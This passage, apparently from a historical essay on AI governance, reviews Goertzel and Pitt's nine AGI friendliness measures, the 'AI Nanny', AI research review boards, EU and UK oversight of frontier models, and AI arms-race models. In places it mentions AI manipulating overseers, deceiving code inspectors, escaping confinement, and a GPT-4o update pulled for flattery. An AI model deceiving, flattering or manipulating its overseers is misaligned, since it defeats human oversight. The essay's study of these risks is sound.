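The LessWrong threads were mostly about what AI developers should not do. Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt wrote for developers who were building AGI anyway, as they themselves were with OpenCog. In February 2012, they proposed nine measures to make advanced AGI systems "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". They offered no guarantee, because they thought nobody could be certain how a mind far more capable than ours would behave. They also thought it impossible to estimate how much the measures would help.

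This fits the position Goertzel had taken in his "Scary Idea" post, where he refused to accept proof of safety as a condition for building AGI. People approach most other dangers the same way. A seat belt is worth wearing even though it doesn't guarantee that a driver will survive. But people can measure how well seat belts work from crash records, and nobody had any records of AGIs.

### What developers would do

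| Measure | What developers would do | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Integrated ethical knowledge | Give the AGI several kinds of memory, with ethical knowledge in each. | It can rely on empathy and habit as well as explicit rules. |
| 2. Ethical teaching in stages | Teach by example, practice and explanation, starting with simple matters. | It understands a principle before it has to apply it. |
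| 3. Stable, hierarchical goals | Write explicit top goals and let the AGI derive subgoals from them. | It is less likely than a person to drop its goals or swing between them. |
| 4. Slow early self-improvement | Build in a strong wish to consult people and other AGIs about changes to itself. | It is less likely to veer off in a direction nobody expected. |
| 5. Close links to the "Global Brain" | Connect it to the internet and to a wide range of people. | It learns its values from more than a few programmers. |
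| 6. Consensus between opposing views | Build online tools for long, serious discussions between people who disagree. | Its goals come from values that many sides can accept. |
| 7. A community of AGIs | Create many AGIs with similar ethics and roughly equal power. | The others can correct one that goes wrong. |
| 8. Software and ethical theory in step | Revise both at each stage, using what the latest systems have shown. | The theory keeps up with the machines. |
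| 9. AGI sooner, not later | Begin serious development while computers are still slow. | Progress is gradual enough to study. |

Goertzel and Pitt identified six kinds of memory in OpenCog's design and wanted ethical knowledge in all of them. For example, OpenCog would form memories of moral situations in which a teacher commented on its choices, and it would start with the goal of earning the teacher's approval. Another component would do the job of mirror neurons, brain cells that may help people feel what others feel. It would detect another character's emotional state and bring it to the center of OpenCog's attention.

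Human players would teach the AI characters in a shared game world. A character would learn to share with its peers before anyone explained justice to it, because the principle would otherwise mean little to it. It would also watch how the teacher treated others, and could ask why if the teacher seemed to break their own rules. This is a sensible way to bring up a child, but a student built to seek approval may learn to please its teacher rather than to be good. Hibbard's happiness rule has much the same weakness.

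Goertzel and Pitt deliberately departed from the human model when it came to goals. People often behave unethically, especially when they have unchecked power over others, and a person who could outwit the rest of humanity might discard ethics altogether. Human empathy also has roots in physical experiences that a robot lacks, such as contact with parents in infancy. Goertzel and Pitt therefore preferred explicit top goals, though they allowed OpenCog some "spontaneous" activity that served no stated goal.

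Goertzel and Pitt suggested protecting each top goal by embedding it in a network of related concepts. If something deleted the goal, the concepts might still influence the system in much the same way. This helps if the goal is good, but programmers will struggle to remove a bad one, which is the problem that Yudkowsky's uncertain supergoals were supposed to solve. They partly allowed for this by adding a top goal of understanding the other top goals better.

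Goertzel and Pitt noted that their plan for self-improvement, with its constant consultation between the AI and humans, was almost the opposite of AI boxing, which cuts a system off from the world. Anyone impressed by Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments would worry that the AI might manipulate the humans during these consultations.

Futurists such as Francis Heylighen use "Global Brain" to mean the combined system of people, computers and the internet. An AGI that controlled characters in many online games could take moral instruction from a large number of players. Goertzel and Pitt proposed giving more weight to players whom others accepted socially. One sign of acceptance might be how often people came back to interact with a player, which developers could easily count, but which would measure popularity.

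### Shared values and a society of machines

Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to work out humanity's values together and then give the result to an AGI as its goals. They called this *coherent blended volition*. In Yudkowsky's theory, a program would extrapolate humanity's values, but Goertzel and Pitt doubted that programmers could write one without making many subtle judgment calls of their own. They modeled their process on a method that had helped end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. People with opposing views explore possible futures together in great detail. The outcome is a blend rather than an average, and everybody has to agree that it keeps enough of the essence of their own view.

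That test is hard to pass even with a roomful of people. Among billions, some would be bound to refuse, and Goertzel and Pitt didn't specify how many refusals would make a blend fail.

The philosopher John Gray Cox developed the idea further in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (2015), arguing that AGIs should learn to negotiate instead of learning moral theories that a single judge can apply alone. He took an example from Michael Sandel's course on justice at Harvard, in which students decide whether a doctor should sacrifice a healthy but unconscious patient to save four dying patients who each need an organ. One student proposed using the organs of one of the dying patients to save the other three. Sandel remarked that this spoiled the point of the example, but Cox thought it was the kind of thinking to encourage.

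Cox admitted that an AGI could learn to negotiate and still be unfriendly. He cited the Athenians, who demanded that the small island of Melos surrender and offered no moral argument, only the fact that they were stronger. Negotiation usually works because each side has something the other needs, and an AGI might stop needing anything from people.

A community of AGIs would face less imbalance, since its members would start out roughly equal. They could police one another best if they could read one another's thoughts. This would be fairly easy for copies of Cyc, a system that stores its knowledge as explicit logical statements, but most AGI researchers doubted that such a system could become very intelligent. OpenCog mixed logic with less readable networks, so its developers had planned, but not yet built, a translation system called Psynese. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that the community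 would offer no protection if one member went through a hard takeoff.

Goertzel and Pitt compared the community to BitTorrent and Bitcoin, networks that stay healthy as long as most participating computers follow the rules. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *[link] Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, one member wanted to keep the AGI's goals in a Bitcoin-like ledger. People would earn points for good conduct and spend them to adjust the subgoals. Changing more important subgoals would take more points, and nobody could change the top goal of being friendly. The member had once seriously worried that a cosmic ray might flip a bit and turn a good AI evil. The ledger would help prevent that, but it would also preserve any mistake in how the programmers had defined "friendly".

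The member who posted the link thought the nine measures wouldn't work in a hard takeoff, but might if a takeoff became possible only some time after the first AGIs. That seems right, because nearly all the measures need time for teaching, consulting or revising theories.

The nine measures also work much better as advice than as a standard. An inspector could confirm that an AGI has explicit goals or that its code is public, but not that its ethical teaching is "rich" or its progress "measured". Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that none of them was particularly well understood.

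### Drawing a line around AGI

Goertzel and Pitt had a low opinion of the main alternative, government action to stop or slow AGI research. They considered bans imposed before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, their term for an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI may arrive fairly soon.

Goertzel and Pitt argued that before that moment, a government couldn't define what it was banning. It wouldn't ban all AI, because people benefit from it too much. They couldn't imagine the United States forcing everyone to go back from Google to the AltaVista of 1997, or setting an IQ limit for video game characters. If it banned AI trading systems, it would somehow have to stop a hedge fund's programmer from replacing the approved statistical code with something more effective.

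A ban on AGI alone would need a test to distinguish it from narrow AI. A workshop of AGI specialists failed to agree on one and instead recommended that evaluators test a system rigorously in several different scenarios, then use their judgment to combine the results. An earlier workshop with US Navy funding had been even less conclusive. The two kinds of AI are hard to separate even within OpenCog, which was explicitly an AGI project but had learning modules that also worked as narrow AI. Its developers had built some of them largely for that purpose.

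After a Sputnik moment, the benefits of AGI would be obvious, and some countries would continue their research while diplomats negotiated. AGI research, unlike nuclear testing, has no physical effects that other countries can detect from far away. If many countries broke the ban, the lead might pass to "rogue nations" that cared less about ethics. The one way Goertzel and Pitt saw for a treaty to succeed was if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment and gave negotiators time.

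The member who posted the link on LessWrong found this case convincing. Others offered counterexamples, including government restrictions on cryptography and on copying other people's work. Someone replied that neither had been a great success, since governments had abandoned the cryptography rules as unworkable and copyright worked only sporadically.

The argument is much stronger against a ban than against regulation. A government can require safety tests or incident reports without making anyone give up a search engine. Lawmakers have also used compute thresholds as a rough substitute for a definition of AGI. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was probably the closest event so far to an AGI Sputnik. As Goertzel and Pitt would have predicted, no major country banned AGI research in response. However, the EU and California did regulate the largest models.

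Researchers still haven't agreed on a test for AGI, but they have become better at measuring how capable a system is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its *time horizon*. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

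A legislature could write a time horizon into a law, which it could not have done with the workshop's conclusions. But the number measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not their variety, so a system that excelled at programming and could do nothing else might score very well. The number also changes quickly. If horizons kept doubling at that rate and a law took two years to pass, they would grow about a hundredfold in that time. Goertzel and Pitt's warning about slow negotiations and fast technology therefore still applies, though their complaint about the lack of tests is now somewhat weaker.

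### Open or closed development

Goertzel and Pitt favored open development, in which anyone can read, use and change the code, as with the Linux operating system. They called this preference an intuition and didn't claim to have a rigorous argument for it. By 2012 the Singularity Institute preferred closed projects.

One of Goertzel and Pitt's reasons for favoring open-source development was a distrust of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". Another was that outside critics can find flaws in a published design that its developers have missed. Open-source programmers have a saying for this, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Secrecy also might not keep the technology away from bad people, because someone could take over the leadership of the group developing it, seize the group's work by force or bribe a member to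 defect.

Goertzel and Pitt recognized that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something terrible. They argued that instructions for many dangerous technologies were already public and terrorists had made little use of them, apparently because people who join terrorist groups are seldom good at turning published research into working machines. This is a fair observation about the past, but they admitted they didn't know how far it would hold. It is also less reassuring for AGI, since a capable enough machine could supply the missing engineering skill.

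Careless builders are a more serious problem than terrorists, because there are many more of them and they mean no harm. Once a project publishes code for a nearly finished AGI, everyone with a copy can decide separately whether it is safe to run. If a single closed group has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is, then with twenty independent groups, each with the same chance of error, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. To bring the total back to 5 percent, public criticism would have to reduce each group's chance of error to about a quarter of one percent.

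Open-source programmers usually respond to bad management by *forking* the project, which means taking the code and continuing separately. This protects people who want better software for themselves, but it doesn't stop the bad version from running. A defender of openness can reply that people with equally good AIs are better able to protect themselves from a bad one. That depends on takeoff speed, because the balance won't last if a week's head start makes someone unbeatable. Goertzel and Pitt themselves imagined one team racing to start a singularity while another tried to restrain it, each using its own fork of OpenCog.

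The dispute is now mostly about whether companies should publish their models' weights. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued much as Goertzel and Pitt had that open models should be safer because many people can scrutinize them, and that wide access keeps power from ending up with a few companies. A year later, writing about superintelligence, he said Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly because they might become global standards.

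Scrutiny is less useful for weights than for code, because nobody can read weights the way they read code. Outsiders can still run experiments on an open model that a closed company wouldn't allow. Publishing weights is also irreversible. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, which it couldn't have done if people had already downloaded the model.

For this reason, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how much harm the model could do. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. Even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in those areas. This method is good and directly addresses the objection about malicious copies, but it covers only the misuse that the researchers thought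 to test, with the training methods available at the time.

Closed development also gains less time than its supporters might hope. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest models American companies offer to the public.

### Should cautious people start sooner?

Goertzel and Pitt thought it would be safer to develop AGI "sooner not later" because early developers would have to go slowly, which would give ethical theory time to keep up. They reasoned that the same ideas would take longer to develop in 2012 than in 2022, because computers and programming tools keep improving. If computers double in speed every two years, they become 32 times faster in a decade, so an experiment that takes a month at the start takes about a day at the end. If everyone waits, somebody less concerned with ethics may eventually have enough computing power to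 rush ahead by brute force.

One commenter in the LessWrong thread called this part of the paper "a little shaky" and noted that Goertzel would benefit if people followed the advice. His interest in the conclusion doesn't make it wrong. He and Pitt were open about the connection, and wrote that this argument was why they were working on OpenCog.

A better objection is that starting early also makes AGI arrive sooner. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2060 if serious work began in 2030, but in 2045 if it began in 2012. With the early start, development would take 33 years instead of 30, but people would have 15 fewer years to work out what goals the AGI should have. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much they can learn without working systems to study. Goertzel thought they could learn very little, while the Institute thought they could learn a great deal.

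The argument also assumes that AI developers don't affect how fast hardware improves. But successful AI has become one of the main reasons to build faster chips, so early progress in AI can shorten the slow period it was meant to take advantage of.

### The AI nanny

Goertzel and Pitt wanted progress slow enough for people to revise their theories at each stage, but they had no reliable way to enforce it. They wrote that an all-powerful world government could do so, but they saw little in history to recommend one. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel proposed another option, which was to build an AGI that would take charge of the world for a while and prevent anyone from creating a more powerful one too early. He followed this with a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012).

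The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which Goertzel considered only a mild superiority. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a huge number of robots. Its programmers would give it several built-in goals and restrictions:

- It should help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods.
- It should block technologies that threaten its ability to do its job.
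- It should not change its goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence.
- It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It should listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals.
- It should hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and that people will become less and less able to monitor them. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely bring about a singularity, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He disliked the idea of a Nanny but compared it to government, which is "odious too, but apparently necessary".

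According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI. Goertzel had already answered the stronger claim that a Nanny would be harder to build than a friendly AI. He found this implausible because a Nanny wouldn't rewrite itself into something vastly more intelligent, so its programmers wouldn't have to preserve its goals through such a change.

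He was right that this removes one very hard problem, but the programmers would still have to choose goals safe for a machine with control of the world. The rule about majority opposition, for example, requires the Nanny to work out what people would think if they knew more. That is a large part of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which Goertzel had dismissed as infeasible.

His confidence that the Nanny would keep its goals is also hard to reconcile with the argument about goal drift he made to Muehlhauser a few months later. He could reply that a machine with explicit goals and a ban on radical changes to itself would drift less, but that may not hold for two hundred years.

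The Nanny would also have to decide which AI projects were dangerous, though Goertzel and Pitt had argued that nobody could define this clearly enough for a law. A superhuman machine could perhaps judge each case without a written rule, but people would then have to trust its judgment without being able to check it.

Critics asked who would install the AI Nanny and whether its builders might secretly program it to obey only them. Goertzel accepted that installing it would require either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one group acting without permission. He thought an open, democratic project would make a secret override less likely. Builders would also have a reason to avoid one, because people who suspected it existed might torture them for the password.

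He also considered what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny took control, when it was too late to undo the mistake. His entire answer was "Oops." That was honest, but the Nanny's builders would still have to get a powerful AI right on the first attempt, which was the problem that had worried Yudkowsky all along.

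## Proposals for AI safety engineering and research review boards, 2011 to 2014

Goertzel and Pitt's nine measures were voluntary. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted panels of experts to examine AI projects before they started and restrict the dangerous ones. He and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, wrote *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which expanded a conference paper Yampolskiy had written in 2011. Both shared the institute's view that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals would destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing them.

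### Engineering instead of ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines moral judgment. The field had grown quickly, but Yampolskiy and Fox thought it had made no real progress. Most of its papers argued over which school of ethics to program into a machine, such as Kant's or the utilitarians'. People don't agree on ethics, so no single code could satisfy everyone. The papers also dealt with machines of roughly human ability or less, while Yampolskiy and Fox were worried about more capable ones.

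Yampolskiy and Fox also thought the aim was wrong. Some researchers had proposed a "moral Turing test", which a machine passes by correctly predicting how people would answer moral questions. A machine could pass it without being motivated to act on the answers. If it did act as people do, it would also make their mistakes, with far more power. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a machine that was "inherently stable and safe", preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than one that deliberates about right and wrong and reaches uncertain conclusions.

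Robin Hanson suggested that people needn't care what robots want as long as the robots obey the law and respect property. Yampolskiy and Fox accepted that this might be enough while machines were about as capable as humans. But laws work because people fear punishment and gain from cooperation, and an AI more powerful than the state could escape the punishment and do without the cooperation. Inspecting the AI's source code might help, since it would be a more direct check on intentions than is possible with humans. But an AI that was good enough at deception could appear benevolent, and then the inspection would do more harm than good.

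They concluded that the machine's goals must aim at what is good for people and cover all human values at once, not just happiness as in Hibbard's draft law. This brings back much of the problem they had hoped to leave to philosophers, because somebody still has to work out what people value and what to do when those values conflict. The main change under their plan is that people would do most of the moral reasoning in advance, and a machine would make no serious moral judgments about anyone until its builders were confident that it would judge correctly.

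Yampolskiy and Fox's "grand challenge" for the new field was to invent safety mechanisms that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof that its next upgrade was safe, and outsiders could check it. But they noted that complex systems contain more bugs, and that a single bug, or a hardware fault after the design was finished, could void the guarantee. They also cited Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness, so an AI might be unable to prove that a successor reasoning by the same rules was safe. On the other hand, the AI would help to preserve its goals, as the car-painting machine does, though this helps only if the goals were right to begin with. They also discussed confining an AI, but only as a stopgap.

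### What a review board would do

Since the 1970s, institutional review boards have overseen medical and social research at universities. Yampolskiy and Fox thought these boards had managed to regulate how researchers run experiments, despite their limited formal power. They wanted similar boards for AI, made up of AI experts trained in the ethical questions that advanced AI raises.

A board would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow projects, such as software for sorting mail or checking spelling, would go ahead freely. The board would restrict possible AGI projects, with measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. It would encourage research on making AGI safe, unless the risks of that research were out of proportion to its benefits.

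Besides the danger to humanity, they gave a reason for review that is closer to the usual work of a medical board. An AGI modeled on the human mind might be able to feel pain, and some experiments on it would then be wrong for the same reason as experiments on unwilling people. They favored building machines that don't suffer or want freedom.

The board's first and hardest task would be to judge from a written plan whether a project was AGI or narrow AI. Goertzel and Pitt's workshop of specialists couldn't agree on a test to distinguish the two. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Because translation is a specific task, a board would probably have classed the project as narrow AI and approved it without restrictions.

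Dangerous projects are also likely to be rare, so a board would often restrict harmless ones by mistake. Suppose a board reads 10,000 proposals a year, 10 of which could lead to AGI, and classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the dangerous projects but also restrict about 500 harmless ones. That might be acceptable if restriction meant a supervisor's visit, but it would be very hard to defend if it meant a ban.

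*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) explains that medical boards often include ethicists and community members as well as scientists, and that they keep reviewing a study while it runs. Both features would improve Yampolskiy and Fox's plan. Repeated review could help a board notice when a translation project turns into something more general. A wider membership matters because AI experts have an interest in keeping their field unrestricted, and in 2011 most of them weren't worried. A board of leading researchers might have been as skeptical as the AAAI panel of 2009 and approved nearly everything.

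### The options in 2014

Yampolskiy returned to review boards in a long survey of the ideas for dealing with AGI, which he wrote with Kaj Sotala of MIRI. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, which first appeared online in December 2014, covered designs for safe machines as well as measures that society could take. These were the main societal proposals:

| Proposal | Example | Sotala and Yampolskiy's assessment |
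|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Some scientists thought AGI too remote to deserve attention. | Unreasonable without great confidence that AGI is remote or harmless, that early work is useless, or that human extinction doesn't matter. |
| Integrate AGIs into society | Hanson wanted a legal system in which AGIs would respect human property, much as workers respect the savings of the retired. | It needs a soft takeoff, and safe AGIs to enforce the rules. |
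| Regulate research | Review boards or an international treaty would restrict dangerous projects. | Generally supportive, but unsure which approach would work best. |
| Speed up safety work | Shane Legg proposed funding teams as a venture capitalist would, and dropping those that made little progress. | The primary solution. |
| Enhance humans | People would copy their minds into computers to keep up with AGIs. | It might buy time, but AGI could come first. |
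| Ban AGI | Bill McKibben pointed out that Japan had once given up firearms. | Not viable. |

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued against doing nothing by comparing AGI to asteroids. A fairly pessimistic estimate is that an asteroid big enough to threaten civilization hits the Earth once every 100,000 years, which makes the chance in a given century just under 0.1 percent. People still consider that danger worth studying, and AGI within a century seemed far more likely. The comparison is a good argument for research, which is cheap, but it doesn't justify expensive restrictions.

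They used the history of British horses to illustrate the weakness of relying on trade. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Employers would always have hired the horses at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed. Humans might likewise have little to sell to AGIs, and an AGI that respected property rights could still trick people out of what they owned.

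The survey describes two regulatory plans with more legal force than Yampolskiy and Fox's boards. The judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board that would review research in dangerous areas and forbid any project that put human survival at undue risk. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty under which experts would decide whether a technology had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If so, countries would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it for a time.

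Sotala and Yampolskiy saw many obstacles to regulation. Goertzel and Pitt had already raised two of them, that AGI has no clear boundary and that research on it is easy to hide. A single country that refused to cooperate might cause a catastrophe, and it would have strong economic and military reasons to refuse. Companies would lobby for rules that suited them, and developers who thought the danger was exaggerated might obey only the letter of the law. Sotala and Yampolskiy still favored regulation, partly because countries had successfully regulated many other technologies, and partly because an AGI arms race seemed one of the worst things that could happen.

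The arms race is a good reason to want regulation, but it is not evidence that regulation would work. The record of regulating other technologies is some evidence, though most of them were easier to define and detect. The survey does not assess review boards separately, and Yampolskiy was poorly placed to judge his own proposal.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that review boards could help safety research advance faster than research that makes AI more powerful, but they admitted that it is often unclear which kind a given project is. Safety researchers later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, which also made chatbots a successful product.

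Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected bans much more firmly, because they knew of no general-purpose technology that humanity had given up for good. MIRI, where Sotala then worked, now proposes a ban. Its plan to count chips relies on the fact that advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories, which the survey had already mentioned.

### What a board could withhold

Medical researchers can't easily avoid review boards, because hospitals control access to patients and funders can require a board's approval. A private AI project doesn't need patients and may not need grants, so limits on funding would mostly affect universities and might push AGI research toward companies that no board could oversee.

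The boards are also designed to prevent a different kind of harm from the one Yampolskiy and Fox feared, which would fall on people who had never heard of the experiment. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that the boards mainly examine a study's direct effects on its participants and pay less attention to its effects on everyone else.

Stanford University has addressed the second problem. *ESR* (2021) describes its Ethics and Society Review, a panel that considers the effects of AI projects on society. Researchers can't receive money from one of the university's major AI programs until they complete the review. In surveys and interviews, 58 percent of those who had dealt with the panel felt that it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. These results are encouraging, but the panel gave advice and mostly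 raised issues such as harm to minorities and biased data. The panel also depends entirely on the university's control of the money.

The best answer to the problem of private projects is to control access to the market, as drug regulators do. A drug company can pay for its own trials, but it can't sell the drug until a regulator approves it. AI companies also need customers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

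Control over sales works well for a company that wants to sell its model, but badly for a government laboratory or a company that keeps its best model for its own use. It may also come too late. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a decision before the research began because they thought the machine might be dangerous as soon as it worked. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

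Control of computing power could fill part of this gap, because the largest models now need many specialized chips. A regulator that controlled those chips could demand to see a project before it started, even if the developer had plenty of money and no interest in customers.

### Outside review in 2025 and 2026

The closest existing equivalent to a review board for AI companies is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes.

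Each company that signs must write a safety framework explaining how it will assess and reduce severe risks. The company must define levels of risk, describe the safeguards each level requires, and estimate when its models will reach a higher one. It must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets an unredacted copy.

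The company must also have qualified outsiders test the model. These testers should get enough information, computing power and time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Where appropriate, testers should also get the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyze what they type into the model without their permission.

There are two exemptions. One applies to a model that is no riskier than another that counts as safe. A model that went on sale before the code appeared can serve as the comparison without the full assessment, as long as there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The other exemption applies when a company has searched early for qualified testers and found none. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable while good testers are scarce,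 but it leaves the company to judge how much its lack of outside testing matters.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute has tested advanced models in partnership with industry for three years. It says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, and hopes instead to establish good practices that might later become formal standards. The three arrangements differ most in who makes the final decision:

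| | Yampolskiy and Fox's board | EU code | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examine | Research proposals | Models, during development and before release | Advanced models |
| Who reviews | AI experts trained in ethics | The company and, unless exempt, outside testers | Government researchers |
| Who decides whether to go ahead | The board | The company, though the Commission can later intervene | The company |

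Under the code, a company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. METR (2025) has published a free template for a framework, with sections on risk levels and on deciding whether to accept them, but each company must still set its own limits. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers make important decisions, such as what "safe" means and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make companies easier to compare without restricting what they choose. Hibbard made a similar complaint about the Institute's guidelines in 2003.

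A company can at least separate the people who take risks from the people who check those risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice requires it to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the work is effective. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to do this, drawing on other safety-critical industries. Those responsible for assurance have some of the duties of a review board, but their employer still makes the decision.

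The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so it will have to rely heavily on what companies and outside testers tell it. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, much as Hibbard wanted inspectors inside design teams.

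Testers also need supervision. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK institute explains that it paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026 after an incident of its own and resumed most of its work once it had tightened security.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a broader kind of outside review, in which auditors would examine a company's practices as well as its models and use confidential information to check its safety claims. Six American companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House. Such an auditor, if given confidential information, could discover that a company had ignored its own framework, or that a model kept for internal use was more dangerous than the ones on sale. Stopping the project would still require a regulator with the power to do so, or a company willing to act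 on the findings.

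## Models of an AI race, 2009 to 2013

An auditor can restrain only the companies that let it in, and a company that slows down for safety may lose to one that doesn't. Carl Shulman examined this problem between countries in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), a paper for a conference on computing and philosophy. Some writers had called for regulation to slow AI down and allow time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat any such regulation, citing the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman looked at how far the nuclear comparison holds.

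He and Stuart Armstrong developed the argument in a 2011 abstract for a book about the singularity. In 2013, with Nick Bostrom, they published a mathematical model of a race in which every team cuts corners on safety even though it understands the danger.

### Why governments might race

Shulman and Armstrong were more concerned about how fast a country could invent things after an intelligence explosion than about armed robots. A country with slightly worse drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. But a government might run an AI version of the Manhattan Project, get a few months of sole access to advanced AI, and use it to speed up all its other research. A rival that developed advanced AI only months later could then be many generations behind in other technology, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely even if it had nuclear weapons.

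Leads of that length have happened before. The first nuclear powers developed their weapons years apart, even though the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and British scientists had worked on it.

The advantage of a lead depends on the speed of the takeoff. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a six-month head start gives the leader five years' worth of ordinary progress. If AI only doubles the speed, the leader gets one year's worth, which is unlikely to be enough to disarm a nuclear power.

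AI also differs from nuclear weapons in the danger of building it. Manhattan Project scientists calculated that a nuclear test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, so no leader had to choose between a decisive weapon and the survival of humanity. We can therefore learn little from the history of the bomb about how leaders would choose. Shulman and Armstrong thought leaders might face that choice with AI. For example, more computing power would let an AI think faster or run in many copies, which would speed up progress but make it impossible for people to supervise the AI in detail.

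An accident would threaten everyone, but most of the benefits would go to the winner. Each government would therefore have a reason to accept more risk than is good for humanity. Shulman and Armstrong also expected the race to favor bad judgment, because the countries with the most optimistic estimates of the risk would be the least willing to slow down. Shulman made a similar point about careless projects on LessWrong that year.

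A reader of the abstract asked whether a race between corporations also deserved attention. It did, because companies have built the leading systems so far.

### Could anyone enforce a treaty?

Shulman and Armstrong thought countries had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable, so one more nuclear power is a limited threat, but a single country that sets off an intelligence explosion could endanger all the others. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI risk* (2012), their 2009 work suggested that such a destabilizing technology might lead governments to cooperate more than usual.

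An AI treaty would be harder to verify than a nuclear one. A nuclear program needs rare materials and large, specialized equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every member country, which Shulman and Armstrong called "incredibly intrusive". Punishment might also come too late. Other countries can sanction a government that secretly builds a bomb, but one that secretly sets off an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to ignore sanctions.

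They suggested that early AI systems might solve the problem. If such systems gave some countries a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those countries could use them to enforce safety rules and take the remaining steps slowly. This might work, but nobody could enforce the rules until somebody had already won much of the race. Like Goertzel's AI Nanny, it would also require everyone else to trust the winner.

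The Singularity Institute drew a different conclusion from the same difficulty. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the benefits of AI and the advantage it would give over competitors "would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce", so the Institute's main approach was to promote friendly AI. But they also recommended research on international cooperation and on avoiding a race that the competitor "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed" might win.

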